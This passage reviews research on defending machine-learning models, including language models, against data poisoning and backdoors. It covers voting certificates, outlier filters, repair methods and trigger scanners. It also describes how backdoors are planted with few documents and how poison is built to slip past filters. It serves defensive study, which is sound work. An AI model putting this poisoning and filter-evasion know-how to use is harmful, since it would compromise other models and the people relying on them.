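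This reasoning requires some knowledge of the genuine data, such as how much they normally vary. It is also harder to say how far off an estimate might be if the contaminated share is unknown. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* describes itself as the first systematic study of that problem in many dimensions. It also notes that for several tasks, including some kinds of regression, researchers have found gaps between the accuracy possible in principle and the accuracy an efficient algorithm can reach.

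### Splitting the training data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, certify individual predictions without assuming anything about how the genuine data are distributed. Their method has three steps:

1. A fixed formula assigns each training example to one of k parts.
2. A separate model trains on each part.
3. For each new input, every model votes for a class, and the class with the most votes wins.

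The formula that assigns each training example to a part must depend only on the example itself, so that an attacker who inserts an example changes only one part. For images, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values. Training must also be repeatable, so that an unchanged part always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi ensured this by sorting the examples and fixing the random seeds.

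Suppose 100 models classify an image, and 60 vote for "cat" and 40 for "dog". One inserted example can affect only one model. At worst, that model switches from "cat" to "dog", which reduces the lead by two votes. After nine inserted examples, "cat" still wins by at least 51 to 49. Ten could produce a tie. Levine and Feizi give ties to the class with the lower number, so the certificate covers ten examples if "cat" has the lower number and only nine otherwise. In a training set of 50,000, nine examples are 0.018%.

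The same reasoning applies to deletions. An altered example counts as one deletion and one insertion, because the change may move it to a different part. A certificate for nine insertions or deletions therefore covers only four altered examples.

The guarantee holds whatever the inserted examples contain, whether wrong labels, correct labels or a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it also covers backdoors, provided that adding the trigger to an input wouldn't fool models trained on clean data. The owner doesn't need to know the trigger, because each certificate comes from the votes on the input as it arrives.

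The owner doesn't need clean training data either, because the proof covers any two training sets that differ by at most nine examples. If the data already contain nine poisoned examples, a vote of 60 to 40 shows that the models would have chosen the same class without them.

### What the guarantee costs

Levine and Feizi report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the models classify correctly with a certificate for a given attack size. The table shows the largest attack for which certified accuracy was at least 50%. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

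| Dataset | Parts | Insertions or deletions | Clean accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% | 76.97% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% | 49.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% | 56.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% | 35.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | none | 44.52% | 23.20% |
| GTSRB | 50 | 20 | 89.20% | 73.94% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 4 | 55.90% | 35.64% |

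The loss of clean accuracy is small for handwritten digits but large for photographs. A single network trained on all of CIFAR-10 reached 89% in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, nearly 19 points more than the best vote here. With 50 parts, each model learns from only about 1,000 images. Using more parts raises the largest possible certificate, which is half the number of models, but leaves each model with less data. On CIFAR-10, the loss of accuracy outweighed that gain.

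These figures are for an attacker who can choose a different set of poisoned examples for each test image. An attacker who has to affect many images with the same few examples would probably do less damage.

Much larger certificates are possible if the attacker can change only labels. The images are then trustworthy, so every model can learn useful features from all of them and use only the labels from its own part. With 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 changed labels, or 0.78% of the training set, at a clean accuracy of 89.02%.

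Even this guarantee may be too pessimistic, because its proof assumes that changing one label is enough to flip a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many labels an attacker would have to change to flip each model's vote. If ten models vote 6 to 4, the usual certificate covers at most one changed label. But if flipping any model's vote takes at least 100 changed labels, then 99 can't alter the result. On CIFAR-10, splitting the training data into ten parts and using this calculation certified the median test image against up to 26.5% more changed labels than using 1,000 parts without it. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, whose training is mathematically simpler than that of ordinary networks.

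*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) presents a method that doesn't split the data. It follows a single model through training and calculates the range of values its parameters could take under any permitted poisoning. But according to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, bounds of this kind can become too wide to be useful after only a few training steps.

### Could a better defence tolerate much more poison?

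Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose an upper limit for every defence. Suppose the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify an input accurately. The conjecture is that no defence can guarantee accuracy on that input if the training set has N examples and many more than

N / n

of them are poisoned. This is a rule about scale, so the true limit may differ by a constant factor. If a task takes 1,000 examples to learn, a training set of 50,000 could tolerate roughly 50 poisoned ones. If it takes only 100, the same set could tolerate roughly 500.

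Intuitively, a learner has to see about n examples to understand the task. If N/n of the N examples are poisoned, a random sample of n will contain one poisoned example on average, so the learner can rarely get a clean view of the task. Wang and colleagues proved the rule for several simple kinds of problem, including one where each class forms a round cloud of points. As in Kearns and Li's proof, the attacker makes one plausible situation look like another. The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can delete examples as well as insert them.

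In another proved case, labels follow no pattern, so the learner has to memorise each input's label separately. If there are 10,000 equally common inputs, a set of 50,000 examples contains about five of each, and an attacker who wants to change one answer only has to overcome those five. Rare examples of the kind Feldman described should therefore be much easier to poison than common ones.

If the conjecture is true, splitting the data and taking a vote is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and the way to improve it is to use models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tested this by training the models on copies of the images altered in more varied ways. At similar certified accuracy, the defence tolerated roughly twice as many poisoned examples on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on GTSRB.

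The conjecture concerns one input at a time, so it may overstate the danger of attacks on overall accuracy. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that different test inputs may require different poisoned examples, so one poisoned set may not be able to affect them all.

Under the conjecture, the tolerable number of poisoned examples grows in proportion to the size of the training set. This is consistent with the finding that a near-constant number of poisoned documents was enough to backdoor language models, because those models were trained without a defence. A defence that takes a vote among models can use extra data to train more models, and so guarantee robustness against more poisoned examples.

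### Certificates for language models

A language model predicts each token from the ones before it. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, point out that a certificate for the tenth token therefore holds only if poisoning cannot change any of the first nine. There are also 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, so models that agree on the substance may still vote for different wordings.

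Ghitu and Wicker separate two guarantees. Stability means that poisoning can't change the answer. Validity means that poisoning can't produce a particular harmful answer, such as advice to mix bleach with ammonia, although it may change harmless details. Validity is often easier to certify. If the votes for the next token are spread over many harmless choices, changing a few votes may change the winner, but it takes more changed votes to make a token win that originally had none.

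Their largest experiment tested an agent that chooses among 150 software tools. They split 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts and trained a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to make at least 249 changes to the data, about 0.5% of it, to make the agent call a different tool. That is close to the maximum that 500 models can guarantee. The agent chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% without fine-tuning, so a certified choice could still be wrong. On one graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 because the 500 models had to run one after another. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but requires far more hardware.

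Certificates for free text were much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker split a set of human preferences into 20 parts and used them to train three models of one to four billion parameters. The basic method certified that about the first six tokens of an answer would stay the same after one change to the data, but less than one token on average after nine changes. Certificates of validity covered more tokens, 20 to 25 for one change and 8 to 9 for nine. A certificate against attackers who must succeed on many prompts with the same poison still covered at least 21 tokens for nine changes.

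They also tested an attack from *PoisonBench*, with 10% of the preference data poisoned. Voting reduced its success rate in the worst case from 48.9% to 5.7%. No certificate can explain this drop, because at that rate nearly every part contains poison. Voting may have worked because each of the 20 models was trained on only a twentieth of the poisoned examples, too few to learn the planted behaviour.

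These certificates cover only the data used after pretraining. Every copy starts from the same pretrained model, so if an attacker has planted a backdoor in that model, all 500 copies may vote for the attacker's answer.

Extending the method to pretraining would leave each model with very little text. Souly and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens, and 250 documents were enough to plant their backdoor. Certifying a prediction against 250 inserted documents takes at least 501 models, even if they all agree, so each would get about 520 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, far smaller than the smallest model in their experiments. If the models disagreed at all, as they usually would on free text, certification would take even more of them.

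Certificates also set their limits in documents, but an attacker may be limited by the number of web pages or accounts they control. Someone who controls one popular site could insert thousands of documents with little extra effort, and a guarantee against 250 poisoned documents would then offer little protection.

### Can an attacker make a trigger impossible to reconstruct?

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that poisoning can't create a cryptographically hidden backdoor if information about the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples. With such a backdoor, an attacker with a secret key could create new triggers at will, while a defender who had seen many of them still couldn't work out the rule.

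If poisoning works, then ordinary training has turned labelled examples into a model that recognises the trigger. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises it too, so any trigger too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the poisoned model.

Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's and defender's success rose together. When the key made the rule as hard to learn as a known cryptographic problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

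The result doesn't cover an attacker who edits the model's weights directly or designs the poisoned inputs around the secret. The defender must also already have examples of the trigger and full access to the model. Kaneko notes that an attacker can make such examples hard to find by using a rare trigger.

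## Can poisoned examples be found and removed?

Certificates limit the effect of poisoned examples without identifying them, but they greatly reduce accuracy or require a lot of computing power. Most practical defences instead try to remove the poisoned examples or repair the model. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) groups these defences by whether they act before, during or after training. Developers can also guard against poisoning earlier, when they choose their data sources.

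### Controlling the sources

An attacker can only use sources that they can write to and the developer collects. Graf and colleagues compared comments and automated advertisements as ways for outsiders to place text on other people's web pages. Unlike the comments, the advertisements never reached the training data, because the collecting software didn't extract their content. The way a developer extracts text can therefore close off a source completely. Leaving out comments would presumably close off another, but it would also remove genuine discussions.

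The usual quality filters help much less. Of the pages that still contained their comments as plain text, 7.2% passed the filters with the original comments and 5.5% with the poisoned ones. The filters removed most pages of both kinds but hardly distinguished poisoned comments from ordinary ones. They check things like length, repetition and language, and a short, well-written false claim can pass all these checks.

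### Removing outliers

Other filters look for poison directly, usually by assuming that poisoned examples differ from the rest. The simplest discards the examples furthest from the average of their class, perhaps the most distant 5%. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested this filter and four others. One measures distance only along the line between the two class averages. The other three respectively discard examples that are far from their nearest neighbours, have a high loss, or don't fit the main directions in which the data vary. None of the existing attacks they tried got past these filters.

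Filters for fine-tuning text have done worse. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language model that rated the quality of each example. Most configurations found no poisoned examples. The best missed most of them and had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 would mean finding every poisoned example and flagging nothing else. The poisoned examples looked like ordinary questions and answers on the subject. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) also concludes that poisoning can survive data-level defences. Its tests included a judge that was given a full description of the attack.

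### Trimmed regression

An outlier filter has to decide what is normal from data that already contain the poison. Jagielski and colleagues dealt with this in linear regression by alternating between fitting the model and choosing the data. Their method, TRIM, needs an estimate of the number of poisoned records. If there are n real records and p poisoned ones, it works as follows:

1. Fit the model to n records chosen at random from all n + p.
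2. Calculate every record's error and keep the n records with the smallest errors.
3. Fit the model to those records, and repeat from step 2 until the loss stops falling.

The method always stops, but it may stop at a bad solution. In the earlier regression through the origin, the true points are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and the false point is (10, 0). If the first three points chosen are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (10, 0), the slope is 0.05. The false point then has an error of only 0.5, while (3, 3) has an error of 2.9, so the method keeps the false point and leaves out a true one. Of the four possible starting sets, only the one without the false point leads to the right line.

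Jagielski and colleagues proved a guarantee for the best possible choice of n records. For ordinary least squares, the argument is short. Let L be the average squared error on the real records of a model trained only on them, and let α = p/n. Choosing exactly the real records would give a total error of nL, so the best choice has a total error of at most nL. It includes at most αn poisoned records, so at least (1 − α)n of its records are real, and their average error is at most

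nL / ((1 − α)n) = L / (1 − α)

At a poisoning rate of 20%, α, the ratio of poisoned to real records, is 0.25. The error is at most a third higher than L on at least three quarters of the real records. The proof requires no assumptions about how the data are distributed, but it doesn't limit the error on the remaining real records or cover the inferior solutions where TRIM may stop.

In practice, TRIM did much better than this bound. On the data about warfarin doses, loans and house prices, its error was never more than 1% above that of the unpoisoned model. Older methods were unreliable. On house prices, poisoning multiplied the error of ridge regression, which discourages large weights, by about 60. The error was a further 3.3 times higher with Huber regression, which gives large errors less weight than squared loss does. Like absolute loss, Huber regression limits the influence of unusual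 answers but not of unusual inputs. RANSAC, which fits random subsets and looks for records that disagree, left the error at 4.7 times its original level.

These tests used attacks designed against an undefended model, so they don't show how TRIM would perform against an attacker who planned for it.

### Spectral signatures

With photographs, raw pixels vary too much for a small trigger to stand out. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) instead used the internal features of a network trained on the poisoned data. The trigger is a strong clue to the attacker's label, so the network learns to amplify it. Their method takes the features of all the images in a class, subtracts the average, and finds the direction in which the features vary most. It scores each image by its squared distance from the average along this direction, removes the highest-scoring images,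 and trains a new network on the rest.

Robust estimates of a mean rely on the same idea. If a share ε of a class is poisoned and lies a distance D from the clean images in feature space, it adds ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance in that direction. Suppose the clean features have a variance of 1 and D is 11. Then 5% poison adds 5.7 to the variance, which is easy to see, but 0.1% adds only 0.12, which ordinary variation could hide. Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the two groups if D² is at least 6/ε. That requires a distance of 11 with 5% poison and 77 with 0.1%, although they didn't try to find the smallest distance that would work.

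The method was tested on CIFAR-10, with 250 or 500 poisoned images added to a class of 5,000. In one case, attack success fell from 92% to 0%. In another, where the poison made the network classify airplanes as birds, the method missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, but the retrained network made this mistake only 2.0% of the time, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without the poison. A filter can therefore miss some poison and still remove the backdoor. Clean accuracy stayed between 92% and 93%.

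Spectral signatures fail if the poisoned images don't stand out in the features. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a test with 100 poisoned images among 800. The defence was given the class to search and flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of classes, none of them was poisoned. Researchers have also applied spectral signatures to models of computer code, as in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025).

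### Tracking the loss

Networks usually learn randomly mislabelled examples late, so a high loss can reveal them. Backdoor examples all share one simple clue to the label, so networks often learn them faster than ordinary images, and the warning sign is instead a low loss.

A fixed cut-off can't separate poisoned images from clean ones exactly, because some clean images are just as easy to learn. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, therefore train a second model to be as good as possible at the backdoor and as bad as possible at everything else. They first train a network normally and take the half of the images with the lowest loss, which contains most of the poisoned ones. They then train the second model to lower its loss on that half and raise it on the other half. They use this model to split the data again, and repeat the process.

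The loss is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. The cut-off is half the maximum loss, so an image counts as poisoned if p is above 50%. The model has become so bad at ordinary classification that few clean images reach that level. The exceptions are mostly genuine images of the attacker's chosen class, which an extra step tries to recover before the final network trains on the clean data.

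This method reduced the success rate of six attacks to below 2% even in the worst case, with little loss of clean accuracy. But most tests used a poisoning rate of 10%, or 5,000 images in CIFAR-10. The method needs enough poisoned examples for the second model to learn the backdoor well, so it may do worse against attacks that use fewer of them. Wu and colleagues found this problem with another defence.

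### Repairing a trained model

Someone who downloads a finished model may never see its training data. The simplest repair is to continue training on clean data, but this may not remove the backdoor. The earlier small regression with a trigger was y = wx + vt, and a single poisoned example had set v to −1. Every clean example has t = 0, so its gradient for v is zero, and v stays at −1 however long training continues. In a real network, the trigger shares parameters with other inputs, so clean training can gradually weaken a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues observed.

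Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compared repairs on two language models with 4 billion parameters. They planted six backdoors in each, which made the model insult the user, refuse a request or insert a secret key into computer code. The table gives averages over the six. Capability means the relative change in scores on standard tests:

| Repair | Needs the trigger? | Attack success: Gemma | Attack success: Qwen | Capability: Gemma | Capability: Qwen |
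|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% | – | – |
| Training on clean data | No | 69.3% | 65.4% | +0.8% | +2.0% |
| CROW | No | 5.0% | 63.3% | −14.8% | −4.5% |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% | 27.8% | +1.6% | +3.9% |
| Training on normal answers to triggered prompts | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% | +0.7% | +1.9% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% | −0.5% | −0.7% |

CROW adds a penalty during training on clean data that keeps the model's internal activity similar from one layer to the next. BD-VAX compares clean and deliberately backdoored versions of the model to look for suspicious parts, then trains the model further. Both methods worked on some backdoors and failed on others.

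Training on triggered prompts with normal answers contradicts the backdoor, which training on clean data does not do. It reduced attack success to 1% or less for the insult and refusal backdoors, but left it between 84% and 92% for the code backdoors. The examples were general instructions, so they probably didn't contradict a behaviour that the model had learned only for programming requests.

NEEDLE, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, edits the weights without further training. It compares the model's internal activity with and without the trigger to find the direction in which it differs, then changes the weights so that later layers no longer add anything in that direction. In both models, this direction overlapped with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one test, removing it raised the share of harmful answers by 14 percentage points without protection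 for the refusal directions and by 6 points with it. NEEDLE was weakest against backdoors that caused refusals, because the behaviour to remove was itself a refusal. Up to 15.5% of those attacks still succeeded.

Removing a backdoor may account for little of the accuracy that a model appears to lose during repair. Fine-pruning, described in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), removes the neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs and then trains the network again. To measure the loss caused by removing the backdoor, *TARE* (2026) applies a repair to both a poisoned model and an otherwise identical one that was never poisoned. In its CIFAR experiments, the reported accuracy loss was 2.51 percentage points, but removing the backdoor accounted for only 0.02 of them. The accuracy loss from fine-pruning fell to zero as the defender got more clean data.

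### Looking for an unknown trigger

The best result in the table depends on already knowing the trigger. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner tries to recover the trigger from the model alone. It has the model generate text freely, since the output may repeat memorised poisoned examples, then looks for recurring strings and tests which ones change the model's behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models backdoored to write insecure code.

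Free generation works less well when the trigger isn't a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this first step of the scanner on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it.

Recognising a trigger when it appears may be easier than finding it beforehand. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Features of the models' internal activity separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the switch, so turning them off might not remove the backdoor. The researchers also had triggered prompts, which the owner of a suspect model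 may not have.

### Attackers who plan for the filter

The outlier filters that had stopped every existing attack failed against poison designed to pass them. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang took the usual two-level optimization problem, in which the attacker chooses poison to do as much damage as possible to the trained model, and added the requirement that the poison pass the filter. With 3% poison, their attacks raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%, despite the filters.

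Anomaly detectors are suited to accidental errors, which occur independently, but an attacker can coordinate poisoned examples so that each looks normal alongside the others. Poisoned examples may not have a high loss either, because the loss is measured after the model has adapted to them. Regularisation limits the influence of any single example, but it has sometimes made the damage worse because the model could no longer fit the few poisoned examples without changing its other predictions.

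The attackers in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test data and the defence, and the models they attacked were simple linear classifiers. The results therefore don't show that every real attacker could do the same.

### What a detector has to assume

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, raise the more fundamental objection that nothing distinguishes a planted feature from a natural one without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained model then tended to classify other pictures containing a hat as cats. Cats in hats are unusual but plausible, so it isn't clear that a detector should flag them. Some triggers also exist without any attacker. For example, adding a tennis ball to an ordinary picture can make an ImageNet model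 classify it as "tennis ball".

Every detector relies on some assumption and fails when an attack violates it. Spectral signatures assume that poisoned examples stand apart in the model's features. Many methods that reconstruct triggers assume that the trigger is small or has a simple form, but an attacker can use a hat as the trigger, which is neither small nor simple. Another filter, ISPL, assumes that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve the model's performance on clean ones, but some clean-label poison can improve it. Splitting the data, training a model on each part and taking a vote assumes that patterns with many examples are enough for good accuracy. The clean accuracy lost by voting shows how far real datasets are from meeting this assumption.

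Khaddaj and colleagues suggest an assumption that an attacker can't easily violate without weakening the attack, namely that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be how well a model does on examples with a certain feature when k of its training examples contain that feature. The strength of the feature is

g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example helps. A backdoor has to be strong at some point, since it must go from having no effect to working reliably with few examples. If some natural feature is even stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one.

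To estimate these strengths, they trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and then searched for the group of examples that most strongly supported one another. They removed the highest-scoring 10% of the data, or 20% in the second test below, and trained again. The table compares robust accuracy, measured on triggered images:

| Attack and poisoning rate | No defence | Spectral signatures | ISPL | Strongest feature |
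|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels A, 1.5% | 19.9% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Wrong labels A, 5% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| Wrong labels B, 1.5% | 49.6% | 78.2% | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| Wrong labels B, 5% | 10.7% | 13.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| Clean-label A, 1.5% | 75.6% | 85.4% | 85.9% | 83.7% |
| Clean-label A, 5% | 41.9% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Clean-label B, 5% | 71.7% | 82.7% | 82.3% | 84.0% |
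| Clean-label B, 10% | 52.1% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

Only the new method from Khaddaj and colleagues restored robust accuracy to above 83% in every test. ISPL did slightly better than the new method in most tests but failed in the last one. Spectral signatures did much worse in these tests than in the original paper, though Khaddaj and colleagues used their own version of spectral signatures.

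The new assumption can also fail. The second test had so many poisoned examples that half of them planted the backdoor as well as all of them did. Adding one more then made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training the networks on 30% of the data instead of half solved the problem, but a defender who doesn't know how much of the data is poisoned may not know what share to use. Training 100,000 large language models is also infeasible.

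*TraceGuard* (2026) follows similar reasoning with less computation. Even when poisoned examples look normal, they must still influence the model. The method looks for examples that rank near the top on several measures linked to this influence. It uses existing encoders (models that turn each example into a list of numbers), so it doesn't have to train the model first. It still has to remove enough poison to stop the attack without discarding too much useful clean data.

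### The cost of removing clean data

When poison is rare, even a filter with a low false-alarm rate can discard a lot of clean data. Souly and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on the equivalent of about 155 million documents, and 250 poisoned ones were enough to create a backdoor. A filter that found 98% of the poison and wrongly removed 5% of the clean documents would remove 245 of the 250, along with about 7.7 million clean documents. The remaining five would almost certainly be too few to create a backdoor, since even 100 had no effect. A filter that found only two thirds of the poison would leave about 83 poisoned documents, so it might also be enough unless the attacker inserted more.

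Filtering can harm a model more than random deletion because filters tend to remove examples that are rare, difficult or unusually influential. Losing 5% of a large corpus at random would probably do little harm, but filters may remove correct but isolated examples that a model may need to memorise, according to Feldman's long-tail argument. Chemists had the same problem when cleaning reaction data, where unusual but correct reactions looked like errors. In Khaddaj and colleagues' tests, removing the strongest features lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Spectral signatures lowered it by 1.1 to 1.4 points, even in the tests where they left the backdoor almost intact.
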